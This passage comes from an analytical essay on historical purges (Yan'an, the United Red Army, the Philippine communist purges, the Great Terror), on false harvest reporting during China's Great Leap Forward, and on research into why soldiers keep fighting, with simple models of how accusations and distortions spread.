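4. **Accusation.** In 1943 the security chief, Kang Sheng, began a drive to "rescue" people who had gone astray. Investigators pushed suspects to admit spying and to name others.

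A Jesuit gave his account of conscience privately to one superior. In Yan'an a member spoke in front of colleagues who also had to prove their loyalty, and one way to do so was to criticize him harshly. He looked evasive if he confessed little, but a long confession gave his examiners material for the next session.

Investigators identified about 15,000 alleged spies in the region, and the party later cleared most of them. Mao limited the damage by ordering investigators to kill no one and arrest few people, and he later apologized for the excesses.

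### The United Red Army

The Red Army Faction was a Japanese student group that wanted an armed revolution. In 1969 police arrested 53 of its members at a mountain inn where they were learning to throw pipe bombs. In 1971 the remaining members merged with another militant group, the Revolutionary Left, to form the United Red Army. Its leaders, Mori Tsuneo and Nagata Hiroko, gathered their followers in mountain cabins in Gunma, north-west of Tokyo. Unseen Japan's *Last Stand* reports that 12 of the 29 people there died in a purge.

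The first accusations concerned small things. Red Army members criticized the Revolutionary Left for coming to joint training without canteens, and Nagata criticized a Red Army woman for wearing a ring. Mori then demanded that members turn themselves into true revolutionaries through *sōkatsu* ("summing up"), Japanese radicals' term for reviewing their mistakes.

The sociologist Patricia Steinhoff, who has studied the group closely, described what followed in a 2007 interview, Neojaponisme's *Dr. Patricia Steinhoff 3*. Mori used violence to speed up the process and made everyone take part. A member who held back risked looking weak and becoming the next victim. Mori also built an ideology that blamed the victims. The leaders attributed deaths to the victims' own "defeatism", so no outcome could count against the method.

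Members left the camp on errands and came back, because they felt obliged to finish what they had to do. Steinhoff attributes their silence partly to Japanese group culture, which at the time offered no good way to say "wait a minute". Similar purges happened in the Philippines and the Soviet Union, so Japanese culture may have made this purge worse but cannot explain purges in general. Members also had reason to fear leaving, since the Revolutionary Left had killed two people who left it in the summer of 1971.

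The police ended the purge without knowing about it. *Terror in Japan* reports that four members escaped one after another, and that police closing in on the camps arrested Mori and Nagata. The others fled, and the last five took a hostage in a mountain lodge and held out for nine days. Police learned of the killings only afterwards, from a 16-year-old survivor who they at first thought was hallucinating.

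The killings also damaged the wider movement. Ill Will's *Fragmentation, Centralization, and Civil War in the Japanese Ultra-Left* cites questionnaires sent to 450 participants in the 1968 protests. Of the answers about why people had left the movement, 25% mentioned despair over the United Red Army killings and 37% mentioned violence between left-wing groups.

### The Philippine purges

The Communist Party of the Philippines, founded in 1968, fought the government of Ferdinand Marcos through its guerrilla force, the New People's Army. In the 1980s it had about 15,000 fighters, a similar number of political workers and about a million supporters, according to de Jong, in *Hunting Specters*. He lists these purges, among others, using figures mostly compiled by an organization of survivors:

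| Campaign | Years | Area | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadena de Amor | 1981–82 | Quezon-Bicol border | About 30 |
| Takipsilim | 1984 | Southern Quezon | About 30 |
| Kahos | 1985–86 | Mindanao | Over 800 |
| Cagayan Valley | Early 1980s to 1989 | Northern Luzon | 300 |
| Missing Link | 1988 | Provinces south of Manila | 66 |
| Olympia | 1988–89 | Manila and national bodies | 20 |

The total for Kahos is especially uncertain. Other estimates run from 400 to about 2,000.

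The first campaign in the table began when an activist let slip that he had dealings with military intelligence. *Cruelty as Policy* (Alporha and Abinales 2023) translates a 1983 memorandum by the regional guerrilla command on the lessons of the hunt. The memorandum prohibited beatings because torture had already produced invented confessions. But it also told investigators to make arrests only once they were sure the suspects were guilty. Since the purpose of questioning was then to get information, an innocent prisoner had no way to clear himself.

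The signs of suspicious behaviour were so broad that investigators could find evidence against almost anyone. The memorandum's list included neglecting political education, working alone and doing badly in self-criticism, which, as de Jong points out, are also what one would expect of untrained recruits. It also warned against people who were unusually attentive to senior members. *Victims of Communist Party purge seek justice* (Sarmiento, 2003) reports that members later came under suspicion for working too hard or being too brave.

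On the southern island of Mindanao, party membership rose from 950 in 1981 to 2,396 in 1985. Most members there had not completed basic political training, and many hardly knew one another. They supported the same party but had not gone through anything like a Jesuit's formation, so Kahos is weaker evidence about closely unified believers than the killings in the Japanese camp.

According to the journalist Gregg Jones, suspicion in northern Mindanao grew in late 1984 after several guerrilla operations failed and police and soldiers arrested several party leaders. In May 1985 the party seized three suspects in Cagayan de Oro City, who confessed and accused members of the regional committee. The island's senior leaders were away at a meeting, and the three people standing in for them ordered a hunt without waiting for them to return. The senior leaders then approved a purge of the whole island.

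The party watched any member named in one confession and arrested any member named in two. Local political officers acted as investigators, judges and executioners, and prisoners could not appeal. The Mindanao leaders tried to stop the purge in late 1985, but it continued until the following spring, partly because their own envoys had come under suspicion.

By its own count, the party could maintain only two of its 15 guerrilla companies on Mindanao in 1986. Alporha and Abinales report that membership fell from 9,000 to 3,000 in three months, but 9,000 is so much higher than de Jong's figure that the two counts probably cover different groups. The fall of Marcos in February 1986 also drew people away from the party, so the purge cannot account for all of the later decline.

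In 1987 the party's leaders judged Kahos "quite successful, although there were excesses", and the organizers of Missing Link copied its methods the next year. A former senior member told Sarmiento that by September some of the organizers no longer knew what they were doing. By then, prisoners had begun to accuse the investigators. Members of the national Executive Committee visited the camp on 1 November 1988, found errors in the interrogations and sentences, and ordered a review of every case. The party released 55 prisoners just before Christmas.

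Robert Francis Garcia, who survived Missing Link and wrote a book about the purges, told Alporha and Abinales that the guerrillas often treated captured soldiers better than suspected comrades. In the summer of 1988, the command running Missing Link held four army lieutenants and a police sergeant for about ten weeks, then freed them. Garcia's explanation is that treating soldiers well made useful propaganda, whereas the purge was secret. If he is right, the presence of outside observers restrained the guerrillas more than loyalty to comrades did.

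### Why the accusations multiplied

Suppose a party has 1,000 members and 10 of them are informers. Its investigators use a test that catches 90% of informers and wrongly flags 10% of loyal members. The test flags 9 informers and 99 loyal members, and misses one informer. Only about 8% of the 108 people accused are guilty. For most accusations to be correct, the test would have to flag fewer than 1% of loyal members.

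The test does so badly because informers are rare. If the investigators apply a second, independent test of the same quality to the 108 suspects, they are left with about 18, of whom 8 are informers. But a forced confession is not an independent test, because loyal people also confess to stop the pain. If 95% of suspects confess whether or not they are guilty, the investigators will have about 103 confessed spies and will be much more confident of their guilt, even though the share who are informers is still 8%.

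Requiring two prisoners to name someone before an arrest can fail as a safeguard even where there are no spies. Suppose investigators arrest ten people in a camp of 100, and each prisoner names five of the other 90 at random. About nine of the 90 will appear in at least two confessions. If the investigators arrest those nine and each of them names five people who are still free, about 18 more will then have at least two accusations against them, and arresting those people would produce still more accusations.

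The interrogators guided the answers, so prisoners' confessions agreed more often than they would have if prisoners had named people at random. Garcia said that interrogators asked "When did you become an infiltrator?" and never asked whether the prisoner was one. In an exchange that de Jong takes from Garcia's book, a prisoner stated his salary as a spy, was told he was lying, and doubled the figure. Some prisoners who maintained their innocence died, while those who invented a story could survive longer.

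### The Great Terror

In the Soviet Union, the state carried out the same process. In 1937 and 1938 the security police, the NKVD, arrested more than 1.5 million people, and Soviet records show about 680,000 executions. Most of the victims did not belong to the party. They included peasants, priests and members of national minorities, so these totals do not measure what believers do to one another. But the party also suffered badly. Khrushchev said in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

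An NKVD order of July 1937 gave each region a number of people to shoot and a number to send to camps. Regional chiefs could ask Moscow for higher limits, and many did, since a chief who found few enemies might seem to be protecting them. Torture, which Stalin authorized, produced confessions that named further suspects. Many Filipino guerrillas escaped purges by deserting, but a Soviet official had few places to go. Stalin's government ended the mass arrests in November 1938 and later shot Nikolai Yezhov, who had run them.

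The Terror of 1937 and 1938 removed three of the Red Army's five marshals and 13 of its 15 army commanders. The army discharged about 34,000 officers in those two years and reinstated roughly a third of them by 1940. In the war against Finland that began in November 1939, about 127,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing, compared with about 25,000 Finns. Konstantin Rokossovsky, whom the government released from prison, later became one of the Red Army's most successful commanders against Germany.

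We can't tell from the Finnish war how much of the Red Army's failure was due to the purge. The army roughly tripled in size between 1937 and 1941, so it would have been short of experienced officers even without the purge, and Soviet planners had also underestimated the terrain and the Finns.

*Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2024) provides more systematic evidence from millions of Soviet personnel records from the Second World War. Soldiers from places that had suffered more repression under Stalin were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they received fewer decorations for personal bravery. The results suggest that fear increased obedience but reduced initiative, which is a serious problem for any organization whose members have to use their own judgement.

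The purges also damaged civilian administration. The government arrested statisticians who had run the 1937 census after they counted fewer people than Stalin expected, which gave their successors a reason to avoid reporting bad news.

### Spies, rivals and empty professions

Real infiltration explains some of the suspicion. Philippine military intelligence planted informers in the party. A former party leader told Sarmiento that some of them were killed in Kahos, along with many people whom prisoners had wrongly accused. But a member of the team that reviewed Missing Link said the team had found no informers. Military payrolls and intelligence files would be much better evidence of who was an informer than confessions. Fewer leaks and failed operations after the arrests would also suggest that real informers had been caught, although mass desertion would make such a drop hard to detect.

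Infiltration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a purge. Lenin defended the police spy Malinovsky when others accused him, and the United Red Army mainly accused the members it purged of weakness.

If the purges were a way for leaders to remove rivals, most victims should have been people who threatened the leaders' power. This explanation fits part of the Great Terror, in which Stalin destroyed the old opposition, but he also killed many loyal supporters. Two of the seven members of the United Red Army's central committee died in its purge, but most of the other victims had little power. De Jong rejects the explanation for the Philippines, where the victims belonged to no particular faction and the purge eventually threatened members of the party's Central Committee.

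A third explanation is that professions of loyalty carry no information when everyone makes them. If everyone in the party of 1,000 swears devotion, including the informers, each member still has a 1% chance of being an informer. Leaders then look for a sign that is harder to fake, such as willingness to denounce a friend. But unlike a strict church's dress code, denunciation may be easier for the uncommitted, since an informer may care nothing for his comrades.

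This explanation predicts that demands for proof will keep rising and that even the most zealous members will come under suspicion, as happened in Japan and the Philippines. But it does not explain why both groups began to purge when they were under pressure from the authorities, since members' professions of belief were just as uninformative in quieter years. De Jong adds that Filipino communists believed their party understood history better than anyone else, so when events went against them, they found it easier to blame spies than to question their doctrine.

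To separate the effects of pressure from those of belief, researchers would need to compare groups that suffered similar losses but differed in how firmly they held their doctrine and how they handled accusations. Garcia thinks due process, with rules of evidence and a presumption of innocence, would have made the main difference. The release of prisoners in 1988 partly supports him, since it followed the first review by people outside the investigating team.

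## False grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Chinese officials reported the harvest figures their superiors seemed to want, much as prisoners in the purges had told interrogators what they seemed to want to hear. The officials did this even though they all served one party and had publicly committed themselves to one plan, the Great Leap Forward. This was Mao's campaign to raise industrial and farm output together by mobilizing the whole population. *Between Two Plenums* (Joffe, 1975) describes how the leaders broadly agreed on the plan and believed that well-motivated people could overcome almost any material obstacle. A famine followed, mainly from 1959 to 1961, with estimates of the deaths ranging from about 16 million to 45 million.

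### From the field to the quota

Chinese farmers measured yields in jin (half a kilogram) per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare). Corrected figures imply that the average field produced about 208 jin per mu in 1958. On 8 June a commune in Henan province claimed 2,015 jin of wheat per mu. By 5 September Guangdong province was claiming 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 450 tonnes per hectare. Officials called such records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, describe a feverish competition to launch them.

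Ordinary totals could grow without any single outrageous lie. Suppose a village harvests 100 tons and each of five levels of the hierarchy raises the figure by just under 18%:

| Level | Harvest it reports (tons) |
|---|---|
| Actual harvest | 100 |
| Brigade | 118 |
| Commune | 138 |
| County | 163 |
| Prefecture | 191 |
| Province | 225 |

The example ends at the true overall rate of exaggeration. In the data of Fan and colleagues, 22 provinces together claimed 417 million tons for 1958, about 2.25 times the 186 million they had harvested. Beijing's own figures then took years to come down:

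| Figure for the national harvest of 1958 | Million tons |
|---|---|
| Estimate by Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, November 1958 | 425 |
| Tan's worst case, and the total the party announced in December | 375 |
| Revised official total, August 1959 | 250 |
| Later corrected total | 200 |

Tan knew that local officials exaggerated, and he had already allowed for it. But exaggeration ranged from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong, so no single discount could have corrected every province's figure. If Tan had halved every claim, his total for the 22 provinces would have been only 12% too high, but his estimate for Shandong would have been twice the real harvest and his estimate for Jilin little more than half. The provinces' errors were also correlated, because their officials were all trying to please the same leader, so agreement among them was poor evidence of a good harvest.

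A change in the procurement rules made these errors more dangerous. From 1955 to 1957 the government based each plot's quota, the grain that peasants had to sell to the state, on past yields and fixed it for three years. In 1958 it began to base quotas on the coming year's expected output. If the government took 30% of the harvest, the village in the example would owe 30 tons under an accurate estimate but 67.5 tons under the province's figure, leaving only 32.5 tons for food, seed and animal feed.

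The state never collected 30% of the falsely reported national harvest. But in 1959 output fell by 15% while procurement rose by 14.5%. If the state took 30% of the 1958 crop, close to its usual share in the mid-1950s, it took about 40% of the 1959 crop. That would have left the countryside with 28% less grain than in 1958, not counting the grain the state sold back to hungry villages.

The reports also reduced the next harvest. Mao worried about storing the supposed surplus and proposed planting less grain. The sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million people had already left farm work, many to make iron and steel. China exported 4.16 million tons of grain in 1959, enough to give about 23 million people half a kilogram a day for a year.

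### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues wanted to find out whether provincial officials knew things that Beijing did not. They could not observe anyone's knowledge, so they inferred it from what each level did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958 provincial governments decided how much to sell back to villages. For the years 1954 to 1966 the researchers estimated equations of this form:

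grain moved = β(year) × (severity of famine) + γ × (population, urban share, procurement, rainfall) + province effect + year effect + error

The coefficient β can differ from year to year, so it shows when each level began to respond. The researchers measured severity in four ways. The version below uses the shortfall in a province's harvest compared with its 1955–57 average, and also controls for local political radicalism. It gives these responses to each 100 tons of shortfall:

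| Year | Change in grain leaving the province (tons) | Change in grain sold back to villages (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −25.5 | +22.6 |
| 1956 | −31.7 | +30.7 |
| 1959 | +6.9 | +15.0 |
| 1960 | −3.4 | +11.4 |
| 1961 | −10.9 | +5.2 |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests, Beijing took less grain from the provinces that had suffered. In 1959 it took slightly more from provinces that had suffered, though the increase is only marginally significant, and the figure for 1960 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Provincial officials were already sending extra grain to villages in 1959. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine up to two years before Beijing acted on it.

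The evidence about the provinces is stronger than the evidence about Beijing, because leaders who fail to help may be ignorant, or they may know and have other priorities. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao would not have knowingly accepted millions of deaths among peasants, the party's main supporters, and that he reversed most of his policies once he understood the disaster. Historians who work in Chinese archives have disputed this. Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports of the horror and still pressed for more grain. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, argues that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that people deliberately ignored it.

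Dikötter cites minutes of a March 1959 meeting at which Mao ordered the party to procure up to a third of the grain and said it was better to "let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians read the remark as a metaphor for cancelling half of the country's industrial projects. The order could do harm whatever Mao meant. A third of the real 1958 harvest would have been only a little more than the state usually took, but a third of the announced 375 million tons was 125 million, nearly three-quarters of what farmers harvested in 1959.

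Some warnings did reach Beijing in 1959, when a few local officials reported shortages. The central government told them to find solutions themselves, and months later they replied that they had the problem under control, although it had become worse. Leaders had few other ways to check. The government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the claims of record harvests, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Beijing relied on provincial governments for nearly everything it knew about a province, whereas the Jesuit general could compare a rector's letter with one from a consultor.

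Even the statisticians depended on the people whose work they measured. Xue Muqiao, who directed the National Bureau of Statistics, advised provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later. The organization therefore still had accurate numbers while its leaders planned with false ones.

In October 1960 Mao learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a Henan prefecture where at least a million people had died. He sent colleagues to investigate and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages. This suggests he no longer trusted the hierarchy, including the men around him. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, visited his home area in Hunan in 1961 and saw how badly the reports had misled Beijing. The government then cut procurement and imported 5.8 million tons of grain that year.

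### Rigid quotas and ambitious officials

If people had shared the poor harvest of 1959 equally, each would have had about 700 grams of grain a day, or nearly 2,500 calories, before setting aside seed and feed. The famine therefore depended heavily on how the state distributed grain. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that rural death rates were higher in regions where farmers produced more food per person. They blamed quotas that did not adjust when harvests fell.

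Suppose two villages each need 200 tons of grain to live on, and the state takes whatever it expects them to produce above that. It expects 300 tons from the first village and 220 from the second, so it sets quotas of 100 and 20. Both harvests then fall 15% short. The first village has 155 tons left and the second has 167, so the more productive village goes hungrier. This can happen even if every official reports the harvest truthfully, if the reports arrive after the state has set the quotas.

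Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas were less rigid. Between 1954 and 1962, provinces with worse harvests usually gave up less grain, except in 1959 and 1960. After the floods of 1954, Hubei's procurement fell from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons, and the province received 450,000 tons from elsewhere, so Beijing could adjust when it recognized a disaster. But a flood is easier to recognize than a poor harvest spread over most of the country. The two explanations are also compatible. False reports made the expected harvests too high, and because quotas were slow to change, those errors led to hunger.

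Ambition may also have affected how much grain officials took. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the Central Committee with those whose leaders were alternates, who could attend its meetings but not vote. They argued that alternates had more to gain from promotion. Excess procurement was about 3% higher in the alternates' provinces, and Kung and Chen calculated that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate. They took this as evidence that career incentives mattered more than ideology.

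These figures are no longer reliable. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the American Political Science Review warned that the article might contain errors that undermine its core findings, and that the original data were unavailable. Kung's follow-up study, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been otherwise similar. The gap in procurement between them was three times as large as the average gap between full and alternate members. The result supports the argument about careers, but it concerns how much grain officials took, not how they described the harvest.

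Pressure also came from the yield targets that the central government assigned to counties from 1958, which varied by location. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties across the boundaries between target zones and found that higher targets led to excessive procurement and then famine. Some of the false reports thus repeated targets set in Beijing.

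### Peng Dehuai at Lushan

In July 1959 party leaders met at Lushan, partly to correct the Leap's excesses. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter that criticized the campaign's radicalism and the widespread false reports of high yields but did not mention famine. Mao circulated the letter and attacked Peng. In August a full meeting of the Central Committee condemned Peng, and he lost his ministry the next month. The same meeting cut the official total for the 1958 harvest by a third, which confirmed part of his complaint.

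Officials had seen caution punished before Lushan. In early 1958 Mao forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, two senior leaders who had urged caution, to confess their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious party leader of Henan, lost his post, while Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for the Leap. From Lushan, officials learned that even criticizing false reporting was dangerous, and that high rank and long service gave little protection. Peng's fate helps explain why officials kept reporting high output as harvests fell, though not why the exaggeration began, since the race for records had started a year earlier.

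Agreement among critics made matters worse for them. That winter, Kang Sheng, the security chief from Yan'an, reportedly said that the criticisms of one soldier, Peng, and one civilian were "in close harmony" (Schoenhals 2008, *Yang Xianzhen's Critique of the Great Leap Forward*). A leader who fears factions may take such agreement as evidence of a plot, even if the critics reached it independently.

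### Why subordinates agree with their superiors

In a 1993 article, *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Canice Prendergast explained why even a sensible reward system can produce this behaviour. A manager wants a worker to investigate something but can't observe his effort, so she compares his report with her own imperfect information and rewards him when the two agree. If he has some idea of what she thinks, he does better by moving his report towards her opinion.

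In a simple version of the model, where the worker has no other information, his best report is:

report = own estimate + [D / (D + N)] × (what he hears she believes − own estimate)

D is the variance of the difference between an official's honest estimate and his superior's, and N is the variance of the error in what he hears about her belief. Suppose he measures 200 jin per mu and hears that she expects 400. If D is four times N, he reports 360. If he knows her belief exactly, N is zero and he reports 400. She then learns nothing from the report, and he could have written it without visiting the field.

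In Prendergast's model, the manager could pay the worker the same whatever he reports, but then he would have no reason to investigate, even though he would also have no reason to lie. She therefore has to trade effort against honesty. She understands the worker's incentives and allows for them, so she loses information but her decisions are not systematically biased. Fan and colleagues think Mao differed from this manager because wishful thinking kept him from discounting the reports enough.

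### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis offered a different explanation for bad collective decisions. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he defined groupthink as a way of thinking in which members of a cohesive group want unanimity so much that they stop assessing alternatives realistically. He argued that groupthink was more likely if the group was isolated, under stress and led by someone who promoted his own solution. Members would then keep their doubts to themselves, press dissenters to conform and mistake silence for agreement. His best-known case was the American decision to support the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

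Later tests supported only parts of the theory of groupthink. In an experiment by Matie Flowers (1977), small teams discussed a crisis in a school. Teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members were friends or strangers made no clear difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) analyzed historical accounts of government decisions and found that faulty procedures, but not cohesion, predicted groupthink. Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) reviewed experiments and separated two kinds of cohesion. Groups whose members liked one another tended to make worse decisions when other conditions for groupthink were present, but commitment to the task tended to improve decisions. Shared commitment therefore does not seem to be enough to cause groupthink, and the leader's conduct matters a good deal.

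Groupthink only partly describes Mao's circle. He and his colleagues did worry together about what to do with a grain surplus that did not exist. But Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun had stated doubts and then withdrawn them under pressure, which looks more like submission than a wish for harmony.

### Belief, ambition and fear

Officials kept a second set of statistics and quietly sent grain to villages that had supposedly produced record harvests, which they would not have done if they had believed their own figures. Belief may explain some of the enthusiasm of 1958, but by 1959 many provincial officials must have known that their reports were false.

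An official might lie knowingly out of ambition, fear or both, but the two motives would lead to somewhat different lies. A frightened official needs only to avoid standing out, so he can match his neighbours' claims. Officials instead tried to beat one another's claims, which rose from 2,015 jin to 60,437, and this suggests ambition. The silence after Lushan fits fear better, since an official could hardly hope for promotion by hiding deaths that Beijing might later discover.

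The relief grain complicates any account based on selfishness alone. Local officials drew on granaries without telling Beijing and risked punishment if it found out, evidently because they wanted to keep some villagers alive. If Fan and colleagues are right that Mao wanted this too, the two levels shared the goal that mattered most. But each official also wanted to keep his own post, and this indexical goal was enough to stop the information from moving upward.

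An honest believer who trusted his own measurement would have reported 200 jin, because the party could not feed its cities with grain that did not exist. But if he also trusted reports of 2,000 jin from neighbouring counties, he might have concluded that his villagers were hiding the rest. Shared belief in the Leap could thus lead officials to treat an accurate measurement as evidence of theft. In early 1959 party leaders in Guangdong concluded that villagers in their province were hiding grain. Mao circulated their report, and officials elsewhere searched for hidden grain.

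Officials who reported honestly also risked losing their posts, and with them the ability to report. After Pan Fusheng was removed, his radical deputy, Wu Zhipu, took over Henan. Under Wu, the province overstated its 1958 harvest by 177%, and local leaders in Xinyang tried to keep starving people from leaving.

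## Ideology and comradeship in combat

A soldier under fire has a stronger reason to free ride than almost anyone in a commune or a party. His rifle will rarely decide the battle, but firing it may get him killed, and his officers often can't see whether he fires. Even so, many soldiers have kept fighting when they could have hidden, run or surrendered. Since the Second World War, researchers have disagreed about whether such men fight for a cause, for the men beside them or out of fear of their own side.

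These motives differ in how far they unite an army. Soldiers who believe in the cause want what their government wants, but soldiers who fight for their comrades may mainly want their own squad to survive. That goal is indexical because it refers to whichever squad holds it, so two squads with the same goal may each prefer that the other lead the attack. Soldiers who fight out of fear need not share any goal with their commanders.

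### Small groups in the German army

German soldiers kept fighting through 1944 and early 1945, even as defeat became more likely. The American sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who had worked on Allied psychological warfare, tried to explain why in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948). They used interrogations and polls of German prisoners, captured documents, and reports by combat observers.

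Shils and Janowitz (1948) concluded that a German soldier in the Second World War resisted as long as his primary group, the squad or section he ate, slept and fought with, held together. The group gave him affection, esteem and a feeling of strength, which limited his concern for his own safety. If it lost its leader, its contact with other units or its food supply, he thought mainly of survival and seldom fought to the last. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, a study of soldiers' letters, quotes Shils and Janowitz's judgement that Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent".

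Some of their evidence came from Allied propaganda. Leaflets that condemned Nazism had little effect on men whose groups were intact, while appeals to physical survival worked better. These results are consistent with the men not fighting for Nazism. But convinced Nazis would have ignored the condemnations too, so the failure of those leaflets doesn't show whether the men fought for ideology or for their comrades.

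Shils and Janowitz also estimated that 10% to 15% of enlisted men belonged to a "hard-core minority" of fervent Nazis, and thought these men set an example for weaker comrades. If commanders had assigned soldiers at random, 65% to 80% of ten-man squads would have contained at least one. A small share of believers could therefore have influenced most of the army through the small groups that Shils and Janowitz credited with holding the army together. Most ordinary soldiers also kept believing in Hitler's good intentions until late in the war.

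Interviews with prisoners probably understate the role of ideology. The most fanatical men were less likely to surrender, and prisoners had good reason to play down their Nazism to Allied interrogators. The interviews also came mainly from the campaigns against the Western Allies, whereas most German soldiers killed in the war died fighting the Soviet Union.

### Losses on the Eastern Front

The historian Omer Bartov argued in *Hitler's Army* (1991) and earlier works that fighting in the Soviet Union quickly destroyed the primary groups, yet the units fought on. In a July 1941 letter in Fritz's study, the soldier Gerhard Meyer wrote that his division had fallen below half strength and lost 80% of its officers but remained in action. In another letter in the study, a corporal from a different division reported 75% casualties in his company that autumn.

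Bartov concluded that ideology and harsh discipline held the German army together. Schools, the Hitler Youth and the army itself taught the men to see the war as a struggle against racial enemies. According to a review of the book in Not Even Past, he thought soldiers still believed that Hitler would lead them to victory after other propaganda had lost its force. Courts sentenced men to death for shirking, while commanders let soldiers terrorize Soviet civilians unpunished. The German military executed roughly 15,000 of its own men in the Second World War, compared with 48 in the First.

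The executions make it harder to credit belief. An army of true believers should have needed fewer of them, and the threat of a firing squad would also keep an unbeliever in the line. The units' survival after such losses is evidence that they didn't depend on long friendships, but it doesn't show how much belief and fear each contributed to keeping them together.

How quickly men form new ties also matters. Suppose a squad loses a fifth of its members each month and immediately replaces them. After six months, only about a quarter of the original men remain, and any two current members have served together for less than two months on average. This squad has no comradeship if such ties take a year to grow, but always has some if men who depend on one another for their lives become close within weeks.

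The historian Christoph Rass's study of the 253rd Infantry Division suggests that cohesion recovered quickly after heavy losses. The German army tried to keep recruits from one region together and to return convalescents to their old regiments. According to an account on Weapons and Warfare, the losses of the winter of 1941–42 damaged the cohesion of the division's companies but did not destroy it, and returning men and new recruits soon restored it. The same account makes it harder to credit comradeship for the recovery, because the soldiers with the strongest ties to one another had often had the most indoctrination. It reports that, on average, three-quarters of the soldiers born between 1910 and 1920 had passed through a Nazi organization, the Reich Labour Service or the armed forces before the war.

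Fritz accepts that ideology mattered but thinks Bartov reduced it to hatred. Many of the letters he read express attachment to the *Volksgemeinschaft*, the supposedly classless national community that the Nazis promised. Criticizing the regime in a letter could bring a death sentence, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence of support, though Fritz points out that nobody forced soldiers to praise it. Several of the letters he uses come from an anthology by students who died in the war, who probably wrote about ideas more than the average private did.

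Comradeship was itself partly a doctrine. Understanding Society's *Psychology of "comradeship" in Hitler's armies* (2023) quotes the historian Thomas Kühne, who argued that the myth of comradeship honoured only what served the group and denounced individual responsibility. A soldier who refused to abandon his squad may therefore have been acting on what he had been taught politically as well as on affection for the other men.

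### Neighbours in the Union army

The American Civil War allows a better measurement because the Union army had few other ways to keep its men from leaving. Pay was low and irregular. About 10% of soldiers deserted, and the army caught fewer than half of them and very rarely executed anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*. *Cowards and Heroes* (2001; journal version 2003), by the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, uses the service records of more than 30,000 men in about 300 companies.

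A company had about 100 men at full strength, often from the same area. Costa and Kahn measured how alike its members were in age, occupation and birthplace. For birthplace they used an index of this form:

fragmentation = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of each birthplace)

The index is the chance that two randomly chosen men in a company come from different places. If 80% of a company came from Ohio and 20% from Germany, the index is 0.32. With four equal groups, it is 0.75. The researchers measured ideology indirectly, using signs such as how early a man had enlisted and how strongly his home county voted for Abraham Lincoln in 1864.

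Similarity and ideology both predicted whether men stayed, and similarity mattered more. In the later book *Heroes and Cowards*, which covers about 40,000 soldiers, Costa and Kahn estimated that group loyalty did about twice as much as ideology to prevent desertion.

That ratio probably understates the effect of ideology. A county that gave Lincoln 60% of its votes also sent Democrats to war, so the county vote is an imprecise measure of any one soldier's beliefs, and this kind of imprecision usually makes an estimated effect look smaller. Similarity within a unit could also include political agreement. History News Network's *Two economists' new approach to Civil War data* describes the more cohesive units as made up of men who "looked, voted, and worshiped like one another".

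Evidence on where deserters went suggests that neighbours in a company also monitored one another. Deserters from areas that had opposed Lincoln tended to go home and stay there. According to The American Prospect's (2009) review of the book, the odds of moving away after returning were nearly three times as high for deserters from areas that had supported him. A man whose comrades came from his own town could expect the town to hear how he had behaved, and the penalty depended on what people there thought of the war. Group loyalty in these companies thus depended partly on the ideology of people outside the army.

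Similarity among the men in a company had a drawback as well as a benefit. Black companies that mixed freed slaves with men born free had higher desertion rates, but the former slaves in them were more likely to learn to read and write. This matches Prat's distinction between teams whose members need to act alike and teams whose members gain by knowing different things.

### Friendship and commitment to the job

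The research on groupthink separated liking among members, which psychologists call social cohesion, from commitment to the task, which they call task cohesion. *Unit Cohesion and the Military Mission* applies this distinction to armies. A gun crew may work very well together even if its members avoid one another off duty, and friendship within a crew does not guarantee that it shoots accurately.

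In 2003 Leonard Wong and colleagues at the US Army War College interviewed American soldiers who had fought in Iraq and reported that they fought mainly for their comrades. *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation in Combat?* (MacCoun, Kier and Belkin, 2006) argued that such interviews could not establish this, because soldiers may not know why they fought, and Wong had not compared closer units with less close ones or measured how well either performed. An earlier statistical review by Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper (1994) had found that groups with more task cohesion, meaning commitment to the group's task, performed better, while members' liking for one another added little. It also found that good performance increased cohesion more than cohesion improved performance.

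Victor Madej had similarly argued in 1978 that the German army's organization, training and skill produced its cohesion, rather than the other way round. Friendship can even work against commanders. In Vietnam, the members of some American patrols trusted one another enough to agree to avoid the enemy and report that they had found nobody.

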